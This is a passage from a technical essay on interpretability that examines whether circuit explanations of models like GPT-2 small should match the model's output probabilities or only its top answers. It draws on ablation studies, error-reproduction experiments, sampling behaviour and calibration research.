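Even components that occasionally change the answer are easy to miss. If ablating a group of neurons changes 0.5% of answers, a test on 100 prompts has a 61% chance of showing no changes. In a search that maximises the logit difference, removing entropy neurons that lower confidence would even improve the score, just as removing L10H7 does on IOI prompts.

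Another common method, direct logit attribution, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix while holding layer normalisation's divisor fixed. It therefore leaves out the main way entropy neurons act, which is by changing that divisor. Holding the divisor fixed can also be inaccurate for other components. Baroni and colleagues found that, for attention heads in GPT-2 small, the average error was about half the size of the average true effect.

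The size of a circuit's parts also matters. If a researcher treats the last MLP layer as a single component, the circuit may include it because its other neurons help to choose the answer. The entropy neurons then keep working with their function unexplained, as in the IOI circuit.

When a circuit leaves out a neuron, mean ablation makes the resulting errors in confidence harder to see because it keeps the neuron's average effect. A circuit without neuron 11.2378, for example, could have about the right confidence on average but be too confident on repeated text. Refitting a single temperature wouldn't fix this error.

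## When a circuit matches the model's answers, does it match the probabilities, and the reverse?

In experiments on real models, researchers have found circuits that give the same answer as the model but with different confidence. Other circuits, which an algorithm built to match the model's probabilities, fail to reproduce most of the model's mistakes.

### Same answer, different probabilities

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits diverge most from the model. The three were the IOI circuit, the greater-than circuit and one that completes Python documentation in a small four-layer model. For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and ran the circuit on all one million pairs, using the replacement prompt to set the activity of everything outside the circuit.

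The results depend heavily on how researchers pair prompts with replacements. In the original datasets, each prompt has a matched replacement that changes little but the crucial words. For example, an IOI replacement has different names but the same object and place. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the test with these matched pairs, but in their main test they mixed the pairs freely. A prompt in which Justin gives Erica a kiss could then run with activity outside the circuit taken from a prompt in which Paul gives someone a drink. The table gives KL divergences in nats.

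| Task | Mean, mixed pairs | Maximum, mixed pairs | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

Matching the pairs removes about 90% of the mean divergence for IOI and 96% for greater-than. Most of the divergence in the mixed test therefore comes from giving the circuit activity taken from an unrelated sentence. The researchers defend mixing by arguing that Wang and colleagues' account of IOI never mentions objects or places, so changing them outside the circuit should not matter. That makes mixing a fair test of whether the circuit accounts for the whole output, but a harsh test of an explanation of how the model chooses between two names, because the object can affect the probability of other words. In eight of the ten worst mixed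 cases for IOI, the circuit's top answer was "them".

For greater-than, the circuit and the model had the same top answer in all ten of the worst mixed cases, despite divergences above 5 nats. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten cases involve only two distinct prompts and the reported logits look inconsistent with the reported divergences. On one prompt, the circuit's two highest logits are within 0.02 of the model's, yet the reported divergence is 5.13 nats.

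The mismatch is clearer in the corresponding results for IOI. In two of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top token is the name the model chose, yet the divergence is above 13. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. When the model puts nearly all its probability on that token, the divergence can't be much more than 10.8 nats. The logits and the divergences may therefore come from different runs.

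The matched greater-than cases are better examples because they don't have this problem. After "The flights lasted from the year 1580 to 15", both the model and the circuit answer "90". The model makes "90" almost eight times as likely as the next ending, while the circuit makes it less than twice as likely. The divergence is 0.56.

A divergence of about the same size can also come with a different answer, so a divergence of 0.6 nats isn't enough to tell whether the circuit gave the model's answer. When the starting year was 1520, the model answered "30" and the circuit "21", with divergences between 0.58 and 0.60. The model's lead was small, with "30" only 1.75 times as likely as "25", so a divergence of under 0.04 would have been enough to make the two equally likely. Six of the ten worst-matched cases were of this kind, though all the circuit's answers were valid later years.

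In all ten of the worst-matched IOI cases that the researchers list, the model gave the right name and the circuit gave the subject's name instead, with high confidence. The mean divergence of 0.59 barely reflects these failures because 95% of pairs had a divergence below 1.65.

Finding the worst case also takes a lot of data. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived how many samples are enough to bound a high percentile of the divergence. Sort n independent divergences and take the one at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ as an upper estimate of the p-th percentile, where ε is a safety margin. The chance that this estimate is high enough is

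F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. To be 95% sure of bounding the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, a researcher needs 1,049 samples. The million pairs are not independent, since they reuse the same 2,000 prompts, and the researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 samples. Even a much larger sample would bound only a percentile, and the true maximum could be higher.

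### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Even an explanation that covers only the model's answers should cover the wrong ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked this by measuring agreement between circuit and model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer.

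On IOI, they counted only the two names as possible answers, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They compared Wang and colleagues' circuit with three circuits that algorithms had found by minimising KL divergence from the model. The algorithms were ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. All the results in the table use mean ablation.

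| Circuit | Logit difference recovered | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Tossing a coin to choose a name would reproduce half of the model's errors. Three of the circuits reproduce far fewer, so they must systematically turn the model's wrong answers into right ones. EAP-IG's circuit reproduces more of the errors, but it has 6,498 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges, while ACDC's has 402.

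Overall agreement is a poor measure of whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors, because those errors are so rare. Wang and colleagues' circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always gives the right name would agree on 99.1% without reproducing any of the errors.

Circuits built to match the model's probabilities do badly at reproducing its errors because the algorithms that find them only make the average divergence small. A divergence of zero on every prompt would guarantee that a circuit reproduces every error. The model erred on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts that the researchers used to find the circuits, so errors had little weight in the average. A circuit can also miss a close error while adding little to the divergence. If the model gives the right name a probability of 48% and the wrong one 52%, a circuit that reverses these two figures has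 a divergence of only 0.003 nats on that prompt.

Giving errors more weight helped only partly. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in the KL score. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also replaced the ablated components' activity with constants trained to minimise KL divergence. The four circuits then reproduced between 8% and 44% of errors.

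Other tasks gave more mixed results. On Python documentation, EAP-IG's circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges of Gemma 2 2B reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors. The model answered 38% of the questions used to find that circuit incorrectly, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain the gap.

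### Do close calls or a simple bias explain the missed errors?

Models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the answer. If near ties were the whole explanation, circuits would do equally badly on near ties that the model gets right. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a prompt that the model answered correctly and on which its lead was within 0.1 logits of its lead on the error. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors.

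On these matched prompts, Wang and colleagues' circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the model's correct answers but only 14.8% of its errors. For EAP-IG, the figures were 81.9% and 42.4%. The gap persisted for all four circuits under all three kinds of ablation tested, so close calls don't explain the IOI result.

Close calls explain more of the result on ARC-Challenge. A circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of all the model's correct answers, but with only 46.7% of those in the matched set, which is lower than its 54.9% agreement on errors. This circuit seems to have trouble with close calls whether or not the model gets them right.

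Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit leans too far towards the right name, but a uniform lean accounts for few of the model's errors that the circuit misses. If it accounted for all of them, adding a constant to the wrong name's logit would recover them. Zhang and colleagues added such a constant, chosen so that agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points, and the circuit reproduced 20.4% of errors, up from 14.2% on the same test set. Larger constants can recover more errors, but they reduce agreement on correct answers further.

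A simple correction worked better on ARC-Challenge with Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The researchers fitted a separate constant for each answer letter and tested the correction on 169 held-out questions. Agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% on errors and from 59.3% to 70.3% on correct answers. Part of what this circuit lacked may therefore have been the model's fixed preference for certain letters. The correction restores that preference without identifying which components produce it.

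### Restoring the missing heads

If a constant can't recover the IOI errors, parts of the model outside the circuit must be causing them on particular prompts. Zhang and colleagues looked for these parts by adding attention heads, each at a particular position in the sentence, to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Their search rewarded reproducing more of the errors, and penalised adding many heads or substantially reducing agreement on correct answers. It selected 63 of the 3,574 possible combinations of head and position.

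They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, on 225 of which the model was wrong.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With a constant added to the wrong name's logit | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| With random additions of a similar structure | 17.3–41.3% | not compared here |
| With the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

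The extension reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%. This figure alone would not have shown the improvement on errors. The loss on correct answers was somewhat larger on another 5,200 prompts, where agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, exceeding the researchers' limit of half a point. The extension also helped under resample ablation, raising agreement on errors from 41% to 61%.

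Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence to the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with its value for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they also held the S-Inhibition Heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

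Other added heads, in the first layer, change how the model represents the right name before the Name Movers attend to it. Copying just this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The argument for using mixed pairs in the adversarial test was that objects are irrelevant to the IOI mechanism, but these results show that objects can affect which name the model chooses. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the circuit did especially badly with "kiss" and "necklace", although their dataset had only eight objects and "basketball" appeared in four of the ten worst mixed cases.

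The 63 additions change which name the circuit chooses, so most of the missed errors are failures even for an explanation meant to recover only the model's answers. That is a reason to include these heads in such an explanation.

### When two scores rank circuits differently

Researchers often have several candidate circuits and use a score to choose between them. Geng and colleagues tested whether the circuit with the lower KL divergence also agrees more often with the model's answers. They ran four discovery algorithms 30 times each on each of four tasks: IOI, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms. They compared pairs of same-sized circuits that the same algorithm had found for the same task. They measured KL divergence on 100 prompts and agreement on answers on another 100, running each prompt with three different replacements.

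A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower divergence does worse on answers. Under resample ablation, 13.2% of pairs were misranked for Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep, and 15.9% for EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG. The rates were 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

Most of these reversals were small. In half of them, the circuits' agreement with the model differed by no more than 0.67 percentage points, or two answers in 300 runs. The difference was 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 reversals. Some of the smallest are probably noise, since a different set of 100 prompts could easily change two answers.

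The problem isn't specific to KL divergence either. Over all four algorithms, KL misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

Using the word "misranked" also assumes that circuits should be judged by their answers. On three of the tasks, Geng and colleagues define the better circuit as the one that more often gives the model's answer. For greater-than, it is the one that more often gives a valid later year. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%, one circuit gives them 90% and 10%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. The first circuit matches the model's answer, but its divergence from the model is 0.49 nats, compared with 0.0008 nats for the second, which answers "John".

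KL misranks this pair by Geng and colleagues' definition, but answer agreement would misrank it if the standard were the model's probabilities. They acknowledge that the two rankings can differ, because a small change near a tie can change the answer while a larger change elsewhere may not. Their experiment shows how often the scores disagree, but it can't show that answers matter more than probabilities.

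The choice of ablation mattered more than the choice of score. Computing KL under mean ablation instead of resample ablation raised the share of misranked pairs from 18.0% to 27.6%, and zero ablation raised it to 41.2%. Some increase is expected, because answers were still measured under resample ablation. But these results mean a circuit can match the model's probabilities under one ablation and do badly on answers under another.

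Geng and colleagues attribute many reversals to the altered inputs that a circuit receives during ablation. They took 100 misranked pairs with a difference of at least half a percentage point and restored the intact model's activity at some of the ablated connections. In 96 cases, the same restoration reversed the KL ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the places where ablated connections enter was enough in 60 cases. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so a suitable restoration usually exists, but a typical one may not work. The restored activity may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute on its own.

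### Confidence that comes from the ablation

Ablation can also make a circuit confident for a reason unrelated to the intact model. Weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, are a clear example. Researchers train these models in the hope that each task will depend on a small circuit that a person can understand. To find the circuit, they prune the model, searching for the smallest set of nodes that still gives a low loss on the task.

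A replication with small language models found that pruned circuits can exploit the final layer normalisation. In the intact model, many nodes may each add a little to the right token's logit. Pruning removes most of these nodes, along with much of the other activity in the residual stream. This lowers the stream's standard deviation, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left.

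Suppose the intact model's stream contains a signal of 2 for the right token and has a standard deviation of 4. Normalisation divides the signal by the standard deviation, giving 0.5. A circuit that keeps only a tenth of the signal, 0.2, but has a standard deviation of 0.2 ends up with a normalised signal of 1, twice the intact model's. Entropy neurons do the reverse when they increase the divisor to lower the model's confidence.

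The replication tested this explanation by recording the divisors in the intact model and using them in the pruned circuit. In the example, the signal would then be 0.2/4, or 0.05, and the circuit would need many more nodes to reach the same confidence. Fixing the divisors did make the circuits much larger for a given loss, so much of the original circuits' apparent simplicity had come from the amplification.

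However, fixing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits behave more like the model. One task was to choose "him" or "her" for the first person named in a sentence with two people. The pruning used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. Many circuits did this and then failed when both people had the same gender, although the larger of the two models tested got 81% of those sentences right. Fixing the divisors made the larger model's circuits generalise better but the smaller model's circuits generalise worse.

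Low loss also doesn't show that the intact model has the behaviour. In a nonsense version of a pronoun task, the "correct" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% on the "correct" word. The nonsense task was harder: it took about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. Comparing either the circuit's answers or its probabilities with the intact model's would have shown that the intact model doesn't behave this way.

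### Two measures in a study of variance

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured both answers and probabilities while studying how much circuits change when the data changes. They made 100 datasets by bootstrapping (resampling the original prompts with replacement) and searched for a circuit with each one. On average across their models and tasks, two of these circuits shared only 56% of their combined edges. The overlap was about 80% when they instead generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

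Very different circuits could also get nearly the same scores. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, six of the seven settings compared produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet one of these circuits and the most typical circuit shared less than 9% of their combined edges. A good match on answers is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the components the model uses.

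Méloux and colleagues measure how well each circuit matches the model by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives a different answer, and by mean KL divergence. They describe the two measures as highly correlated in all their experiments, but the figures don't support the conclusion that answers and probabilities usually match together. The table gives some of these figures, including results for subject-verb agreement, the choice between singular and plural verbs.

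| Model and task | Source of variation | Circuit error | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Bootstrap | 11% | 0.0000012 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | New datasets | 3% | 0.000047 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Paraphrased prompts | 1% | 0.000043 |
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | Bootstrap | 8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, subject-verb agreement | Bootstrap | 80% | 0.000016 |

For IOI, circuit error falls from 11% under the bootstrap to 3% on the new datasets, while the divergence becomes almost 40 times as large. But the two measures rise together across the three tasks in Llama 3.2 1B under bootstrapping, so the claimed correlation may hold for some of the results.

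The divergences are also too small to be consistent with the circuit errors. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any token can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL/2). With a mean divergence of 0.000016, the average difference can't exceed 0.3 percentage points. For such differences to change 80% of the answers, the model's two leading tokens would have to be within about one percentage point of each other on most prompts. A divergence of exactly zero would mean the circuit and the model have identical probabilities, so their answers couldn't differ on 8% of prompts.

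The paper doesn't explain the scale. One possible cause is the default setting of PyTorch's KL function, which divides the total by both the number of prompts and the vocabulary size. Llama 3.2's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so 0.000016 would then mean about 2 nats, which fits with 80% of answers changing. But rescaling wouldn't explain the zero, or why the two measures move in opposite directions for IOI.

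## Does an explanation that ignores confidence misstate how the model behaves?

The argument against explanations that recover only the top answer has three steps:

1. What a language model does with a prompt is output a probability distribution over the next token.
2. An answer-only explanation fits many different distributions, and those distributions lead to different conduct in systems that use the model.
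3. An answer-only explanation therefore leaves out part of the model's behaviour.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction, but several sources clearly support its first step. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso write that, on a task's inputs, a circuit should produce the same output distribution as the full model. *MechRL* includes the same standard in its definition of faithfulness. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes the more general point that a language model's output is the whole distribution and that picking a word from it is a separate decision.

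Other researchers require more than task success but don't go that far. Zhang and colleagues require a circuit to reproduce the model's particular errors, but they check this by comparing answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* treats the logit difference as a measure of the model's confidence in one name over another, and prefers it to counting changed answers. Both positions are compatible with rejecting the first step.

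### Leaving out and misstating

Wang and colleagues' procedure for IOI ends with "output the remaining name". If this describes only which name the model prefers, it omits confidence without misstating it. But it is wrong about half the time as a literal description of what GPT-2 small outputs when sampled, because the model gives the right name an average probability of 49%.

A circuit run as a model, however, always produces probabilities, because it ends in a softmax. In the four-token example, Circuit A gives "Mary" a probability of 86%, while the full model gives it 64%. Anyone who uses the circuit's output to predict the model's will overestimate how often the model outputs "Mary".

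The researcher can reply that the claim covers only the top answer and that the circuit's probabilities are a by-product of ablation, which they partly are. On that reading, the explanation omits the model's confidence rather than misstating it. But then the researcher can't also cite the share of the logit difference or loss that the circuit recovers as evidence for the circuit, because both scores depend on confidence.

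Judging a circuit by accuracy alone can also misstate the model's answers. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, *Certified Circuits* reports 95% accuracy for its circuits and 78% for the full image classifier. If both figures come from the same images, the circuits are right and the classifier is wrong on at least 17% of them, so the circuits describe the classifier's mistakes poorly.

### Ten draws from one prompt

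The second step of the argument is that different distributions lead to different behavior. Suppose someone runs the four-token prompt ten times and independently samples one token each time. The chance that all ten are "Mary" is about 1% for the full model (0.644¹⁰) and about 23% for circuit A (0.865¹⁰).

The gap depends on how the system samples. Besides setting a temperature, many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The table compares the full model with circuit A under several sampling settings.

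| Outcome in ten draws | Full model | Circuit A |
|---|---|---|
| All "Mary", temperature 1 | 1% | 23% |
| All "Mary", temperature 0.6 | 12% | 70% |
| At least one "John", temperature 1 | 28% | 2% |
| At least one "a", temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 61% | 0% |
| All "Mary", always taking the top token | 100% | 100% |

With top-p sampling, the difference in confidence changes which tokens can appear. The full model's probabilities reach the 95% threshold only when "a" is included with "Mary" and "the", but circuit A's reach it with "Mary" and "the" alone, so circuit A can never produce "a".

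Each token a model samples becomes part of the next prompt, so differences accumulate. Aboulalaâ considers a model whose top token has a probability of 45% at every step. Ten sampled tokens would all be the top token only about once in 2,900 tries. (The paper gives one in 5,900, which matches a probability of 42%.) An explanation of the top token at each step would describe a text that the model hardly ever writes.

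### Systems that take only the top token

When a system uses greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, the model's confidence has no effect on what users see. Any circuit that agrees with the model's top answer at every step produces exactly the model's text, whatever probabilities the circuit assigns.

Users of the leading commercial models now have little control over how the model chooses each token. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from their requests unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off, so its users can't request greedy decoding or read the token probabilities. Google ignores temperature settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards and plans to reject them in later models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the same settings can return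 an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of their code, requested a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) from every provider that accepts the setting, but only Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3 Flash used it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 models rejected or ignored the same request. It warns that a single wrong answer from one of these models may be a chance result of sampling rather than a stable property of the model.

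Most published settings use ordinary sampling. *AIDABench* (2026) lists a recommended temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, and 0.6 for Kimi K2 Turbo. Aboulalaâ reports a default temperature of 1.0 for developers using OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but notes that the companies don't disclose the settings they use in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Sampling may affect individual outputs more than average quality. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 models on writing programs that generate 3D objects. For the Pro and Flash versions, quality at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 differed by no more than the spread between runs, despite a warning in Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* that temperatures below 1.0 can cause looping or worse performance. Someone who cares only about the average score on such a task could reasonably ignore the difference between sampling and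 greedy decoding.

So the greedy objection defeats the second step for systems that decode greedily, but the leading commercial models normally sample. This reply is incomplete because circuit researchers mostly work on small or open-weight models, whose users can still choose greedy decoding. Outsiders can't run circuit tests on the closed models that force sampling.

### Near-ties and small changes

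Even under greedy decoding, a model's confidence can determine whether a change alters its answer. In the four-token example, the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "the" by 1 in the full model and by 2 in circuit A. Adding 1.5 to the logit of "the" makes the full model answer "the", while circuit A still answers "Mary". An explanation can therefore get every original answer right and still mispredict the effect of a change.

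This depends on where the change enters. If it enters before the scaling, circuit A doubles its effect along with everything else, so "the" gains 3 and overtakes "Mary" in circuit A too. An error that only scales the logits therefore doesn't alter which of these early changes flip the answer, though it does alter which later ones do. Errors in the relative sizes of the leads matter even for early changes.

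Scores based on answers and on logits can describe the same intervention very differently. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports an experiment that replaced the whole residual stream on IOI prompts. The logit preference for the original name fell by 124% on average, enough to reverse it slightly, but the chosen name changed on only 55% of prompts.

A circuit that matches the model's confidence on average can still choose a different answer when two answers are nearly tied. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated circuits to match the model's overall error rate, the circuits still did not consistently reproduce its specific wrong answers.

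### Deciding whether to answer

A system can also use probabilities to decide whether to answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so it pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold for answering is 75%. "Mary" is the top answer in both the full model and circuit A, with a probability of 64% in the full model and 86% in the circuit. If the system treats that probability as its chance of being right, it abstains when it uses the full model and answers when it uses circuit A.

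With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing Kalai and colleagues, points out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a system that always takes the top token gets the same score whatever its confidence, so an explanation of only that score can ignore confidence.

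A threshold is useful only if the probabilities track how often the model is right, and the evidence on this is mixed. Aboulalaâ stresses that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration about which token comes next, not about whether a statement is true. Nakkiran and colleagues theorize that calibration extends to the meaning of whole answers when a model is trained with cross-entropy loss and can estimate, before it writes the first token, how its probability is spread over possible answers. They expect step-by-step reasoning to break the second condition, because the answer then depends on reasoning the model has yet to write.

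*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that post-training can worsen the calibration of both next-token probabilities and whole answers. It also cites work in which the confidence that instruction-tuned models state in words is better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when it comes from the user.

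Raw token probabilities are still worth explaining when they are poorly calibrated, though poor calibration is a good reason not to base thresholds on them. If post-training raises a model's confidence on a prompt without changing its answer, the same answer-only explanation fits the model before and after, so it won't help a developer find the source of the overconfidence.

### Rare outputs

An output that a model almost never produces can still matter if the model answers billions of prompts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an output with probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ ordinary samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which plain sampling would take too many samples to be practical.

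A circuit that always matches the model's top answer can still misstate the probability of rare outputs by many orders of magnitude. Doubling every logit, as circuit A does, squares the odds of each token relative to the top one. Suppose the top answer has nearly all the probability and a harmful token has a one in a million chance. Doubling the logits reduces that chance to about one in a trillion. Over a billion prompts, the model would produce the harmful token about 1,000 times, but according to the circuit's probabilities, it would almost certainly never appear.

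This error in the harmful token's probability adds only about 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence, which researchers are unlikely to notice. Rare outputs are therefore a reason to check more than the top answer, but they don't justify relying on KL. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a separate family of scores for judging estimates of very small probabilities.

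Other methods estimate the probability of a rare output without explaining it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They periodically shift sampling towards partial texts that, based on the model's internal activity, seem more likely to end in the rare event. This was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

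Such rare events usually involve whole texts, while most circuit explanations cover one token. Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens at each step, so a rare token may never appear in practice, but it can still produce a very unlikely text made of fairly ordinary tokens. An explanation of the full next-token distribution on one prompt would cover only one step in generating such a text.

### Tokens that have nothing to do with the task

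One objection to the first step is that the model outputs a whole distribution, but the behaviour under study may be only part of it. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while the IOI task is about two names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* shows how researchers narrow the behaviour on purpose. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not the components that make the answer a country, because both answers are countries.

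Aboulalaâ distinguishes using a model to choose a label, which requires only the ranking of the leading candidates, from generating text by sampling, which requires the whole probability distribution, including the unlikely tokens. In Aboulalaâ's example, the implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, so a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. A circuit that gave them a combined probability of 0.03% would imply that only 14% of such texts contain one.

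A related complaint is that irrelevant tokens can dominate the KL divergence. They can, but the divergence splits exactly into parts, so a researcher can see where it comes from. For IOI, with "names" meaning the two names in the prompt:

KL = KL(name or other word) + p(names) × KL(between the names) + p(others) × KL(among the other words)

The first part compares the total probability of the two names with that of everything else. The other two parts each compare the probabilities within one of these groups, weighted by the model's total probability for that group. The table gives the results for circuits A and B and for the circuit that swaps "the" and "a".

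| Circuit | Name or other word | Between the names | Among the other words | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: doubles every logit | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.212 |
| B: raises "the" | 0.191 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.246 |
| Swaps "the" and "a" | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The complaint is justified for the swapped circuit, because its entire divergence comes from words that have nothing to do with the choice of name. But only 0.027 of circuit A's 0.212 divergence comes from those words, and the rest is an error in the model's confidence about the names themselves. The first step therefore supports only a narrower claim, that the behaviour includes the probabilities of the tokens the task concerns. Whether it also includes the probability of producing a name at all depends on how the researcher defines the task.

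KL also has numerical problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found infinite values for a small Pythia model because some tiny probabilities had been rounded to zero. The software errors that Yang and colleagues found in KL scores affect 341 of the 739 edges in the published IOI circuit. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that a KL-based measure of how much a model relies on its written reasoning became unstable when the model put nearly all its probability on one answer. These problems are reasons to compute KL carefully or use another measure, but they do not undermine any of the three steps of the argument. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the KL results led to the same conclusions as logit and probability differences.

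Scores that include the rest of the vocabulary can change which components look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The effects at the last token of the subject's name were 4.3 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times as large when measured by logit difference. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends using both kinds of score, because probabilities show how the answer ranks against the whole vocabulary and whether a change is specific to that answer.

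### The cost of a fuller account

Explanations that cover more of the output tend to be larger and harder to read. Reproducing most of GPT-2 small's IOI errors took 63 additions to a circuit of 26 heads, just to match the model's answers. An explanation that also covered the probabilities could easily be larger still. A reader may learn more from the three-step procedure than from a list of thousands of edges that matches the model more closely.

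The extra work of explaining confidence is a practical reason to leave it out, but it doesn't show that the explanation is complete without it. The amount of work also varies a great deal. If refitting one temperature is enough, the explanation only has to add the components that set a single number. If the model's confidence varies from prompt to prompt, the explanation also needs parts such as entropy neurons, but GPT-2 small seems to have only a handful of these. The argument from noise is a fair reason to leave out variation that has no identifiable cause.

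## Can an explanation be complete for the answer alone?

Explaining confidence takes extra effort, and there is also a principled reason to leave it out. An explanation answers a particular question, and someone who asks why GPT-2 small preferred "Mary" to "John" hasn't asked how probable "Mary" was. Philosophers of science developed this idea long before anyone looked for circuits in language models, and some of the most rigorous interpretability methods already rely on it.

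### Explanations as answers to questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The question has a topic, which is the fact to explain, a contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. For example, someone might ask why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, or why he ate it rather than refusing it. Eve's offer of an apple explains why he didn't eat the pear, but explaining why he didn't refuse requires his motives.

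On this account, an answer is complete if it gives at least the information requested. An explanation of how GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" could therefore be a complete answer to one question, even if it leaves out the other 50,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary.

Van Fraassen also distinguishes how well an answer explains a fact from how probable it makes the fact. In one of his examples, ten of 1,000 possible outcomes have a probability of 9.9% each and the rest are very unlikely. New information lowers the probability of one of the ten to 9% but puts every other outcome below 0.1%. The information makes that outcome stand out from the alternatives, so it can help to explain the outcome while making it less probable.

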